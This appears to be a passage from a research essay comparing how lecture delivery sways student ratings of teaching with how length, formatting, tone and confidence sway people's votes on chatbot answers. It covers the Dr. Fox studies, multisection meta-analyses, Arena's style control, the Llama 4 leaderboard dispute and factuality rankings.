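Attention may still explain when smooth delivery helps learning, because smooth speech is not always interesting. Dr. Fox's lively lectures had jokes and warmth, while the smooth voice in the 22-minute lecture was only calm and confident. In the first two laboratory experiments, smooth delivery raised neither students' motivation to learn the material nor their scores. In the next-day experiment, students reported somewhat more motivation after the smooth lecture and scored higher. The cocoa students found the smooth version clearly more interesting and motivating, and they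 also learned more from it. This is a loose pattern across a handful of experiments, and the 31-minute lecture doesn't fit it. Witherby and Carpenter note that the dull delivery of that lecture reduced interest and motivation, yet students learned as much.

Students' expectations of a lecturer may also matter. In a 1977 experiment by Leventhal, Perry and Abrami, an enthusiastic lecturer who made good use of the blackboard raised quiz scores only among students who believed the lecturer was inexperienced. Students who expected an experienced teacher did equally well with the dull version. Similarly, in online experiments by Tikochinski and colleagues, a prestigious introduction made up for an unexpressive teacher. Perhaps people listen if they have some reason to think it worthwhile, and a lively manner is one of several such reasons.

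All of these experiments also covered only a single lecture. *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* reports that, after a smooth lecture, students said they would be more willing to attend the class. If they did attend, good delivery would improve learning in a way that a test the next day cannot detect.

### Polished lectures and hard work in physics

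In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Louis Deslauriers and four colleagues at Harvard looked for the same illusion in a real course. They ran their experiment in two semesters, with 149 students in all, during two consecutive meetings of an introductory physics class in the twelfth week of term. They split each class at random between two rooms. On the first day, one room had an active class on static equilibrium while the other had a lecture on it. On the second day, when the topic was fluids, the rooms swapped methods. Both instructors taught both ways.

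Both classes covered the same example problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems as fluently as possible while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups, and the instructor then gave the same solution. The person who wrote the 12-question tests had seen only a list of learning objectives, and the instructors had not seen the tests.

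After the active classes, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test and 0.56 lower on a scale of how much they felt they had learned. They were also less keen to have all their physics courses taught that way. These results compare the averages of two teaching methods, though the researchers call the pattern a negative correlation. They do not mean that, within a class, the students who felt they had learned most had learned least.

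To link the result to fluency, the researchers looked at how strongly students agreed that the instructor "was effective at teaching". Students who rated the instructor highly reported feeling 0.51 standard deviations more learning, and once the analysis controlled for this rating, the teaching method no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. In interviews, students said they took "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth. Still, the rating is a weak measure of fluency because it reflects general approval. Students also gave it on the same survey as their answers about learning, so the two could easily be correlated for reasons unrelated to fluency.

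The interviews with 17 students are more persuasive. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, 14 mentioned frustration or confusion, and 16 found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. They seem to have taken the effort of solving problems as a sign that they were not learning, when that effort probably helped them learn. Students who started with a better grasp of mechanics judged their own learning somewhat more accurately, which fits the idea that beginners rely on cues like smoothness because they have little else to judge by.

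Students do not always prefer lectures. In a randomised trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt that they learned more in active sessions than in lectures, on both days and on all four questions. The researchers suggest that students with a degree and a year of medical school can judge their learning better. That is plausible, though the trial did not compare them with beginners, and the content was different too.

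The Harvard pattern appears in milder form elsewhere. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 77% of students in courses with little group activity agreed that they had learned a great deal, against 67.5% in courses with a lot of it. The students were not randomly assigned to courses, so the gap could partly reflect who takes which course.

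Students may react less negatively to active learning as they get used to it. In a later course, Deslauriers's team gave a 20-minute talk near the start of term about why smooth lectures can mislead and effort can help. By the end of term, over 65% of students said they had come to think better of active learning. The team had no comparison class without the talk, so some of that change may have come from a term's experience of the method.

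### A whole semester with the same instructor

Fluency might matter less by the end of a course, when students have better evidence of their learning from months of classes, assignments and marks. *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students’ Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* tested this with 606 students in 25 sections of introductory psychology at Texas Tech University. Fourteen graduate students taught the sections from the same textbook.

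Students answered nine questions about their instructor's delivery, including speech, eye contact, posture and use of slides, and the researchers added the answers into a fluency score. Students who rated their instructor as more fluent also believed they had learned more of the course material, and they gave the instructor a higher rating. Their final grades were only slightly better. Fluency correlated .13 with grades, so it accounted for under 2% of their variance. Fluency was still linked to how much students felt they had learned after the researchers adjusted for grades.

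When eight of the instructors taught the course again the following semester, new students ranked them for fluency in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of .81). But two of the nine fluency questions asked how well the instructor explained information in a meaningful way and responded to students' questions, which are part of teaching as much as delivery. The same students supplied both the fluency scores and the estimates of learning, so those who liked an instructor could have rated both higher.

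The weak correlation with grades is also hard to interpret. Most sections had three or four exams, largely multiple-choice, but the instructors did not have to set the same ones. A grade of 85% from one instructor may represent more learning than 85% from another, and such differences would partly hide any effect of fluency on learning.

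## Whether end-of-term ratings follow learning in real courses

A multisection study uses a large course taught in many parallel sections, each with its own teacher but all with the same syllabus and final exam. This avoids the problem of unequal exams, which made the Texas Tech results hard to interpret. Students rate their teacher shortly before the exam. The researcher averages the ratings and the exam scores within each section, then correlates the two sets of averages. If students learn more from teachers they rate highly, the sections that gave high ratings should also have high scores.

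The researcher compares sections instead of individual students because a student who is doing well may like the teacher for that reason alone. Such students would produce a correlation between ratings and scores even within one class, where everybody had the same teaching.

Randomly assigning students to sections spreads keen students evenly, so popular teachers don't get credit for the scores of those they would otherwise attract. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) point out in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* that universities rarely allow this. Some researchers therefore predict each student's exam score from earlier results and compare sections by how far their scores differ from the predictions. This method misses anything that earlier results don't reflect, such as a new interest in the subject.

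In *The Dimensionality of Student Ratings of Instruction*, Abrami, d'Apollonia and Rosenfield compare multisection studies with laboratory experiments, whose results many researchers doubt will carry over to real classrooms. Multisection studies use real teachers and exams but lack the control that the Dr. Fox tapes provided. An enthusiastic teacher may also explain things more clearly or cover more material, and a correlation between ratings and scores cannot show which of these mattered.

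### A correlation that shrank

Peter Cohen's 1981 meta-analysis, *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, combined 41 studies of 68 multisection courses. Exam results correlated .43 on average with students' overall rating of the instructor and .47 with their overall rating of the course. Instructor ratings accounted for about 18% of the variance in section scores. Cohen concluded that students "do a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers". The paper has hundreds of citations. In a sample of the research, Greenwald (1997) counted 15 publications critical of ratings' validity from 1976 to 1980 and only three from 1981 to 1985.

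Uttl and colleagues went back to the original studies and found that Cohen had given each one equal weight, although more than a third had ten sections or fewer and some had only five. A correlation from five sections must exceed about .88 to be statistically significant, compared with .63 for ten sections and .36 for thirty. If journals prefer significant results, a small study is likely to be published only if chance has made its correlation very high. The published studies fit this pattern, since the correlations above .90 came from studies with few sections and large studies mostly found weak correlations.

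To correct for this, Uttl and colleagues used a method that relates each study's result to its precision and estimates what an infinitely large study would find. They applied it to Cohen's data and to Kenneth Feldman's 1989 review, which extended Cohen's work to 31 aspects of teaching. The table shows some of the results.

| What students rated | Published average | Weighted by study size | After small-study correction (95% interval) |
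|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor overall (Cohen) | .43 | .38 | .27 (.10 to .42) |
| Course overall (Cohen) | .47 | .35 | .11 (−.15 to .35) |
| Instructor's skill (Cohen) | .50 | .43 | .17 (−.03 to .37) |
| Organisation (Feldman) | .57 | .43 | .05 (−.21 to .31) |
| Clarity (Feldman) | .56 | .38 | .11 (−.15 to .36) |
| Stimulating interest (Feldman) | .38 | .34 | .06 (−.40 to .50) |

The correction removes most of Feldman's strong correlations, but the intervals are wide enough that several true values could still be moderate. The weaker correlations don't rule out a benefit from clear teaching, which Land and Combs found in a controlled experiment.

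A 2009 meta-analysis by Clayson, *Student Evaluations Of Teaching*, found that the average correlation between ratings and learning fell from .33 to .13 when larger studies were given more weight. But Clayson entered Cohen's entire meta-analysis as a single study with 35 sections, which makes the lower figure hard to trust. Uttl and colleagues therefore did their own search and found 97 multisection studies. The average correlation was .23, but after correcting for small-study effects it was .12, which means ratings accounted for about 1% of the variance in section scores.

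Studies that adjusted for students' earlier results or ability found weaker correlations (.12 on average before the small-study correction) than those that did not (.30). This would happen if strong students tended to end up with popular teachers. Uttl and colleagues analysed the 34 adjusted studies separately and, after applying the small-study correction, found a correlation of −.06, with an interval from −.17 to .07. They concluded that the relation is zero and suggested that universities focused on learning may want to stop using ratings to measure teaching effectiveness.

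The average correlation is about zero, but the studies disagree widely. The three largest adjusted studies, all of economics courses and all from a single paper, covered 190, 119 and 85 sections and found correlations of .04, −.26 and −.09. The next two, with 82 and 75 sections, found .21 and .29. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as wide as the one between −.26 and .29 in studies of this size. Ratings may track exam results in some courses and not in others, in which case no single correlation describes them all.

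### Random assignment and results in later courses

The US Air Force Academy offers conditions close to those of an ideal multisection study. Its students must take about 30 core courses, cannot choose their professors, and sit common exams. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students from 2000 to 2007 and concentrated on introductory calculus. The registrar's computer assigned students to classes of about 20. Carrell and West tested whether the assignment was random by comparing each real class with 10,000 simulated ones, and found that the mix of ability in the real classes was consistent with chance. Professors marked the calculus exams together, each taking one question for every student, so a lenient marker could not raise the scores of one class alone.

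The academy also requires every student, including humanities majors, to take later courses that build on calculus. Carrell and West could therefore measure how much each calculus professor's students learned by the end of the course and how well they did afterwards in subjects such as physics and aeronautics. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised calculus scores by about 0.05 standard deviations, and professors' effects on later results varied by about as much. But the professors whose students did best in calculus tended not to be those whose students did best later.

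In Carrell and West's study, calculus professors with higher ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus but worse in later courses. Ranking professors by how well students said the instructor had helped them learn gave an order that correlated .36 with their order by calculus results and −.31 with their order by results in later courses. Students' answers about how much they had learned showed the same reversal, which makes this the field evidence closest to educational seduction. The professor who ranked last for results in later courses ranked sixth for ratings.

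Students of more experienced professors scored lower in calculus but higher in later courses. Carrell and West could only speculate about why. Every professor sees the exam in advance, and newer ones may stick closely to what it will test while experienced ones teach the subject more broadly. Students who did badly in calculus might also work harder later to make up for it.

The negative correlation between ratings and later results is less secure than it looks. Carrell and West estimated each professor's effects on calculus results and on later results, then ranked professors by each estimate. The two rankings correlated −.68, but the statistical model behind the estimates implies a correlation of only about −.15 between the effects themselves, indistinguishable from zero. If professors who rank high on one estimate mostly rank low on the other, ratings that correlate positively with one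 will tend to correlate negatively with the other. In a summary of results across subjects in the paper's 2008 version, Carrell and West more cautiously called ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement.

*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) found the same reversal at a civilian university, Bocconi in Milan. The university had randomly assigned students who entered in 1998 to a new class for each compulsory course. All the teachers of a course covered the same material and used the same exam, and students filled in the rating forms before sitting it.

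In the 2011 version of the paper, Braga and colleagues measured a teacher's effectiveness by how well students did in their other compulsory courses, in the same term and afterwards, after allowing for class size, the mix of students and the teacher's age and rank. Grades in those courses differed by about 0.23 standard deviations between students of the best and worst teacher of a course. A teacher one standard deviation more effective than average received ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to drop from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the exam for the teacher's own course received higher ratings.

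Braga and colleagues explain this with a model in which good teachers make students work, students dislike the effort, and weaker students dislike it most. Students then rate the whole experience, including the effort. Consistent with this model, ratings agreed better with later results in classes with more students who had scored high on the entrance test. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, although the form asked about the whole term and they filled it in before that day's lecture. The weather is clearly a bias by Marsh's definition, because it affects ratings and has nothing to do with effective teaching.

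Another explanation that Carrell and West considered is that students work harder after a bad teacher leaves them with poor marks, which would make bad teachers look effective. Braga and colleagues checked for this in the Bocconi data by recalculating effectiveness with students' earlier grades held constant, and the estimates barely changed.

In *Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness*, Boring, Ottoboni and Stark used data from a French university where all first-year students took the same six courses. One professor lectured to about 900 students, who also met in sections of 10 to 24 with separate instructors. Students could not choose individual instructors, so the assignment was close to random. The researchers concluded that student ratings mostly do not measure how effectively instructors teach. But section instructors shared the teaching with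 the lecturer, so an exam on the whole course may be an imprecise measure of what each section instructor contributed.

### How strong the correlation could be

A weak correlation between ratings and section scores may not mean that students are poor judges, because section scores are themselves a poor measure of teaching. Carrell and West's figures make it possible to estimate how poor. They put the variance that calculus professors contribute to scores at 0.0028, the variance from whatever else differs between classes at 0.0255, and the variance among individual students at 0.7012. Averaging a class of 20 divides the last figure by 20. If ratings measured each professor's contribution perfectly, they would correlate with section averages at

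√[0.0028 / (0.0028 + 0.0255 + 0.7012/20)] ≈ .21.

So the corrected average correlation of .12 from the 97 studies might be more than half the highest correlation possible with perfect ratings. That maximum would be higher where teachers differ more than they do under the academy's common syllabus, or if ratings rose whenever a particular class happened to go well.

This calculation weakens the argument that students cannot tell good teaching from bad, but it does little to help a promotion committee. At the academy, a professor one standard deviation above average added about 0.6% to students' final marks, so even an accurate ranking would mostly separate professors whose students learned nearly the same amount.

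### The case for ratings

Marsh defends ratings by checking them against many criteria rather than relying on any one correlation with exam results. He finds them reliable, reasonably valid and mostly unaffected by the influences that critics call biases. Ratings depend mainly on the instructor and much less on the course, and an instructor who repeats a course tends to get a similar profile of scores.

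Marsh also relies on the structure of the ratings. Analyses of nearly 5,000 classes, across many subjects and several levels, found the same nine aspects of teaching each time. When the instructors of 329 courses rated themselves on the form their students used, their answers fell into the same nine groups. A review by Kulik and McKeachie had found similar aspects in other questionnaires. If students just gave high ratings to teachers they liked, their answers would be unlikely to separate organisation from enthusiasm so consistently.

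D'Apollonia and Abrami defend ratings on nearly opposite grounds. They think ratings mainly reflect one general teaching skill, made up of delivering instruction, encouraging interaction and evaluating students' learning. They estimate that this skill has a correlation of .47 with learning after statistical correction, and they call ratings moderately valid. On this view, as on Marsh's, ratings aren't wrong just because delivery influences them.

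As with the silent clips, stability is weak evidence of learning. Ratings of separate aspects are better evidence that students notice differences between teachers, but a student can accurately report that a lecturer is lively without knowing whether anybody learned much. The correlation with exam results is still weak when separate scores are included. Uttl and colleagues repeated their analysis using the average correlation across every item that each study reported. The result was .17 over all the studies and .06 in those that adjusted for ability, even before the small-study correction.

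Agreement with other judges is also mixed. In the study Marsh reviewed, visiting colleagues barely agreed with students or with one another. D'Apollonia and Abrami's figure of .47 comes from the same kind of multisection studies as Cohen's. Uttl and colleagues did not reanalyse it, but the doubts about small studies presumably apply to it too.

Marsh's strongest point is that exam results are not the only thing that matters. Carrell and West cite research by Florian Hoffmann and Philip Oreopoulos in which students with a highly rated professor were less likely to drop the course and more likely to take others in the subject. An enthusiastic lecturer might have this effect, and a common exam would not measure it. However, the students were not randomly assigned to professors, so those already keen on a subject may have chosen the popular ones.

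### What belongs to enthusiasm, to learning and to neither

Squaring the correlations from the field studies gives a rough limit on how much of the variation in ratings follows learning. The result is 18% for Cohen's original figure, 5% for the uncorrected average of the 97 studies and about 1% after the small-study correction. The academy's ranking of professors by calculus results would give 13%, but the relation is negative when professors are ranked by later results. Learning from the course probably accounts for less than a tenth of the variation, unless section scores are too noisy to show a stronger relation.

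The share of variance in ratings that follows delivery is much harder to estimate. Ambady and Rosenthal's average correlation of .59 between ratings and judgments of silent clips corresponds to about 35% of the variance, but the true share could be from about 6% to 64%, and some of it may reflect skill.

Multisection studies measure delivery by students' ratings of it. *Student achievement and perceived instructor effectiveness* (Smith, 2022) reports Feldman's finding that ratings of a teacher's speaking skills accounted for at least 10% of the variance in achievement, which would make good delivery a modest help to learning. But Feldman's correlations for organisation and clarity, which were among his strongest, nearly disappeared after the small-study correction, and there is no obvious reason why the correlation for speaking skills would hold up better. Cohen found that ratings of skill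 and structure were significantly related to exam results, but ratings of rapport, the aspect closest to warmth, were not.

The Bocconi students rated separately how well a teacher generated interest in the subject, and the most effective teachers got lower ratings on this question too. Students who resented the workload may have marked a teacher down on every question, so this result doesn't show that lively teachers charm students and teach them less. Nobody recorded whether the teachers with high ratings were more animated.

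Some of the variation in ratings comes from factors other than delivery and learning, such as the weather, and marking may be another. Krautmann and Sander, cited by Braga and colleagues, found that teachers who gave higher grades got better ratings even when their students had learned the same amount. The total effect of these factors is unknown.

These shares cannot be added up and the remainder assigned to bias, because they come from different universities and different kinds of rating, and they overlap wherever good delivery helps people learn. To separate them, a researcher would need ratings, exam results and an independent measure of delivery for the same randomly assigned classes. Ambady and Rosenthal had no exam results, and Carrell and West had no independent measure of delivery. Carrell and West could have obtained one by filming the academy's calculus classes and having strangers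 rate the clips.

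## Length, formatting and confident tone in people's votes on chatbot answers

Delivery is easier to measure independently in a chatbot's written answer than in a lecture, because a program can count the words, headings and bullet points and nobody has to film a class. Sites that collect votes on chatbots have made such counts since at least 2024 and can compare them with millions of votes. Until recently, they had much less evidence on whether the winning answers were correct.

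Arena, which has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is the best known of these sites. In 2026 it reported more than ten million monthly users and 82 million votes.

### From a vote to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types any question, two models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site hides the models' names until the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking counts only votes that people cast before seeing the names. This stops a company's reputation from swaying votes directly, the way the lecturer's reputation swayed ratings in some of the Dr. Fox experiments. But visitors often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and then they are no better able to spot mistakes than Dr. Fox's listeners were with game theory.

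Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, which gives every chatbot a strength, β, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

Equivalently, A's strength minus B's equals the log-odds that A wins, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. A computer then searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

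The formula also predicts the results of contests that never took place. If A beats B 60% of the time, the log-odds of A winning are 0.405. If B beats C equally often, A should beat C with log-odds of 0.81, a win rate of about 69%.

Adding the same amount to every model's strength leaves the predicted win rates unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between strengths. Leaderboards therefore fix one model's score and usually convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%.

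### Taking style out of the ranking

A ranking built this way records who won but not why. Style control is an attempt to remove the part of a model's success that comes from presentation. It adds terms to the formula for the differences in style between the two answers:

log-odds that A wins = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each *z* is a difference in one feature, such as length, and each γ, estimated from the votes, measures how strongly people respond to that feature. The strengths then reflect whatever the style terms don't explain.

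Suppose, as a made-up example, that model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, so its log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. A tends to write longer and more heavily formatted answers, and the style terms account for 0.3 of the 0.405. That leaves 0.105 for the difference in strength, which corresponds to a win rate of 1/(1 + e^−0.105), or about 53%. On the Elo scale, A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 18.

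The calculation can separate style from strength only because a model's style varies from question to question. A model that usually writes long answers sometimes writes the shorter of the two, and if it wins less often in those cases, the calculation attributes the difference to length.

*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, controlled for length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so a gap between 20 and 40 tokens (words or parts of words) counts for much more than one between 500 and 520. The table gives the estimated γ for each feature.

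| Features in the calculation | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length affected votes far more than formatting did. Voters seem to prefer answers with lists when the calculation ignores length, but most of that preference disappears once length is included, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. If LMSYS scaled each feature by its standard deviation, the length coefficient of 0.249 means that, between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes.

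That is a modest advantage per vote, but it can change the order near the top of a leaderboard a lot, because models there often have similar scores. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth. Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth, and the top model stayed first.

LMSYS admits that this analysis is still observational, with the "chickens" and "eggs" problem that Ware and Williams had complained about in classroom studies. In its example of a reasoning question, an answer that works through the steps is both longer and more likely to be right than one that doesn't. If people vote for the answer because it is right, the calculation still credits some of the win to its length and lowers the score of the model that wrote it. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials to settle such questions.

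### Length, formatting and the time an answer takes

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes from a different setting. Scale, which supplies data to AI developers, runs a chat application where users talk to a model of their choice. The application occasionally shows them another model's answer beside the chosen model's, without naming either, and asks whether they prefer the left one, the right one, both or neither.

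An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Ties presumably account for the rest. But 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, and an answer that much longer probably also covers more, so these raw win rates cannot show how many people were voting for length itself.

Users also preferred richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests that people may take a wait as a sign of careful thought. Slower models may also be better, though the evidence for that was mixed. When Scale compared versions of Anthropic's Claude with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning versions did better on difficult questions but had no consistent advantage on the easier ones that most people asked.

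Some OpenAI models in the comparison often returned plain text, while their rivals' answers appeared with headings and bullet points. Controlling for formatting alone moved o3, one of the OpenAI models, from ninth place to fifth. Controlling for length and loading time as well moved it back to ninth, so a model's apparent penalty for style depends on which features the analyst includes.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a study of automated judges, included a small test that isolated the effect of formatting on people's choices. Two people compared 30 pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with formatting, and chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Most of the AI models that judged the same pairs chose the formatted version far more often.

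The result fits LMSYS's finding that formatting has little effect on people once length is held constant, but it is weak evidence. With sixty judgments, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be 50%. The AI judges were also allowed to declare a tie. If the two people were too, 57% may be a clearer preference than it looks, because some of the other 43% would be ties rather than votes for plain prose.

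### Assertive answers and the errors people miss

Long answers win votes, but a preference for length does not show that people misjudge what they read. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording leads people to misjudge answers. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either assertively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Other instructions made the language simpler or more complex. One group of paid raters scored the quality of 1,500 answers from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were.

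Changing the tone can also change the content, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves. The paid raters missed many factual errors, and they missed more when the answer was assertive. The raters thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but Hosking and colleagues found fewer, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

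This is a stronger result than a preference for assertive answers would be, because the raters were judging facts and could be wrong in a way they couldn't be about their own taste. Those who looked for errors and overlooked them made a mistake by their own standard. The main weakness is that Hosking and colleagues counted the missed errors using their own judgment, which they acknowledge is not strictly unbiased.

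Assertiveness also correlated at .68 with overall quality scores, but this figure is less informative because better answers may simply sound more confident. The cautious instruction also raised the models' refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, although Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main comparison of errors.

A separate experiment with 900 answers tested which errors lowered the overall quality score most. Refusing to answer had the largest effect. Factual errors, and errors in restating what the user had written, had much less effect. Some of the answers were decoys that the models had written for a different question. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although irrelevance doesn't make a statement false. Similarly, some of Dr. Fox's students rated the livelier lecturer as more knowledgeable.

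*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment that varied confidence and correctness separately. Participants read right and wrong answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, each with an indicator showing high or low confidence. They judged the high-confidence answers slightly more accurate (3.77 against 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation). Actual correctness also affected their judgments but accounted for less than 1% of the variance. When participants learned which answers had been right, their trust fell further for the high-confidence answers (by 0.57) than for the low-confidence ones (by 0.41).

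The effect of confidence is much smaller here than the Hosking results might suggest. Most of the indicators were labels, percentages or graphics shown with the answer, and readers may pay less attention to those than to confident wording. The fall in trust also suggests that readers penalize misplaced confidence, but only if they discover it, and people who vote on a chatbot's answer and then close the page usually don't.

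### Cheerful and warm answers

In 2025 LMArena, which runs the voting site, extended style control to emotional tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a language model sorted answers into five groups, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

These win rates are not adjusted for which models wrote the cheerful answers. The site's operators had noticed that newer models were more expressive, and newer models also tend to be better. In the calculation that adjusts for model strength, length and formatting, the figure for a very positive tone was 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The number of emojis had almost no effect of its own (−0.004).

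The tone groups also partly reflect substance. In one of the post's examples of a very negative answer, somebody asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot correctly replied that this had never happened and that the question was nonsense. In its example of a merely negative answer, the chatbot complains about the wording of a riddle and then concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. An adjustment for tone would treat the accurate correction as a matter of tone. Some of the votes against grumpy answers may also be votes against wrong ones.

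Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suspects that many of these votes came from people who had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun and liked the model that did it well.

An experiment by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, avoids these problems by keeping the content the same and changing only the tone. The 199 people in the analysis answered six multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot, which gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Half the participants saw the answers in a neutral tone. The others saw the same answers rewritten in a warm tone, with emojis and emotional words, "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer to continue at the end. Participants earned a small bonus for each answered question and were free to search the web.

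Participants agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but when the chatbot was wrong, it named the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a kind of animal rather than an individual. The effect of warmth did not come from people checking less. Checking depended mostly on the person, with some checking everything and others nothing, and on how much they already trusted chatbots.

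The study measured what people chose to believe, not which chatbot they liked, so it is not direct evidence about votes. It probably understates the effect of warmth, because participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, against 5.66 for the warm one. However, the six questions were ones that chatbots tend to get wrong, and warmth may matter less when people have a better idea of the answer. The earlier research that Yazan and colleagues review is mixed. One experiment found that warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, but another found that users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its advice was worse.

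### The Llama 4 dispute

A developer that knows what voters like can design a model to supply it. In April 2025 LMArena publicly criticised Meta for entering a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised "to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, had advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

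An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second on LMArena, while the standard version, added later, ranked 32nd. LMArena publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons.

Meta had some defence, because the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and it had put "Experimental" in the model's name, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta had not made clear that the score did not apply to the freely available model. LMArena acknowledged that its rules lacked a specific ban on customised versions by promising to update them.

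Style control would have given only a partial warning. With it on, the experimental model fell from second place to fifth, still far above 32nd. Either the customised version was also better in substance, or Meta had tuned it in ways that a count of words, headings and bullet points misses. LMArena's sentiment analysis, published the same month, slightly supports the second explanation, because the experimental Maverick was among the models that dropped when the calculation also accounted for tone and emojis. But the difference in rank exaggerates the gap between the models. The Decoder points out that many models on the leaderboard have nearly the same score, so a small difference in votes can move a model many places.

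Developers can still test unreleased models on Arena under codenames, and Arena says that companies test varying numbers of versions before choosing one. Since September 2025, it has marked scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. This protects the public from the kind of confusion that arose over Llama 4, but a company can still release whichever version voters liked best.

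### How the sites now handle style

The French government runs its own voting site, compar:IA, through its culture ministry and digital affairs directorate. The site opened in October 2024 to collect preferences in French, which is scarce in the data used to train language models. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Voting works much as it does on Arena, except that visitors don't need an account and learn the estimated energy use of each answer after they vote. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula.

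Its operators warn that voters may prefer answers that are longer, more confident, more conversational or have more emojis to concise or cautious ones, even when the information is about as good. They suspect that some people vote without reading both answers carefully. They also worry that faster answers may seem more fluent or reliable, which is the opposite of what Scale found about waiting. These cautions come largely from other people's research, and Termignon and colleagues do not estimate the size of each effect in their own votes.

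They do not regard the votes as spoiled either. They think most of these effects come from how people judge, not from mistakes in data collection, so the site cannot easily prevent them. Instead, it publishes the conversations and votes so that researchers can look for the biases afterwards. Voters do not have accounts, so researchers cannot tell whether pupils, professionals or all voters prefer long answers.

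Arena now adjusts its rankings for more than style, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of ordinary one-to-one chats into contests between two random models. In these contests, people favoured the answer on the left and models made by the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term to its ranking formula for each preference, just as style control does for length.

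In August 2025 it also found that style affected votes differently when models answered using web search, and it returned its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry formula while it studied why. If the effect of a long answer varies with the task, a single γ for all questions will be too large for some and too small for others.

In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that includes factual accuracy (*Product Changelog*, 2026). Software takes a sample of contests and breaks each answer into separate claims. AI agents then search the web and estimate how likely each checkable claim is to be true. The answer with the higher average wins a second contest, on factual accuracy. An answer that makes no claims cannot lose to one that makes false ones. The combined ranking gives these results a weight of 25% and people's votes 75%, but visitors have to switch it on.

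By then, Arena had checked more than two million claims from about 170,000 contests. In ordinary chats, 87% of the claims were true. Models that people preferred tended to be slightly more accurate, but the relation was weak. According to Arena, Anthropic's models were generally more popular and OpenAI's newest models generally more factual. Some popular models, including Meta's muse-spark-1.1, dropped heavily as accuracy counted for more.

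This is the closest the voting sites come to the test that Ware and Williams gave their students, because it measures substance separately from approval. A weak relation between the two doesn't by itself show that style misled the voters. People also vote on poems, advice and how well an answer fits the question, and a model can be perfectly accurate by saying nothing useful. The average also ranks an answer with one trivial true claim above an answer with ten substantial claims, nine of them true, so it penalises some of the thoroughness that may be winning votes.

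### Whether rewarding good form is a mistake

Arena argues in its description of the factuality ranking that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do," because formatting and prose are part of communicating well. This argument has considerable merit. A reader following a recipe is better off with numbered steps than with a paragraph, and somebody anxious about a medical result may reasonably prefer a kind answer to a curt one with the same facts. Marsh made much the same case for lively lecturers, and clear speech helped students learn in Land and Combs's experiment.

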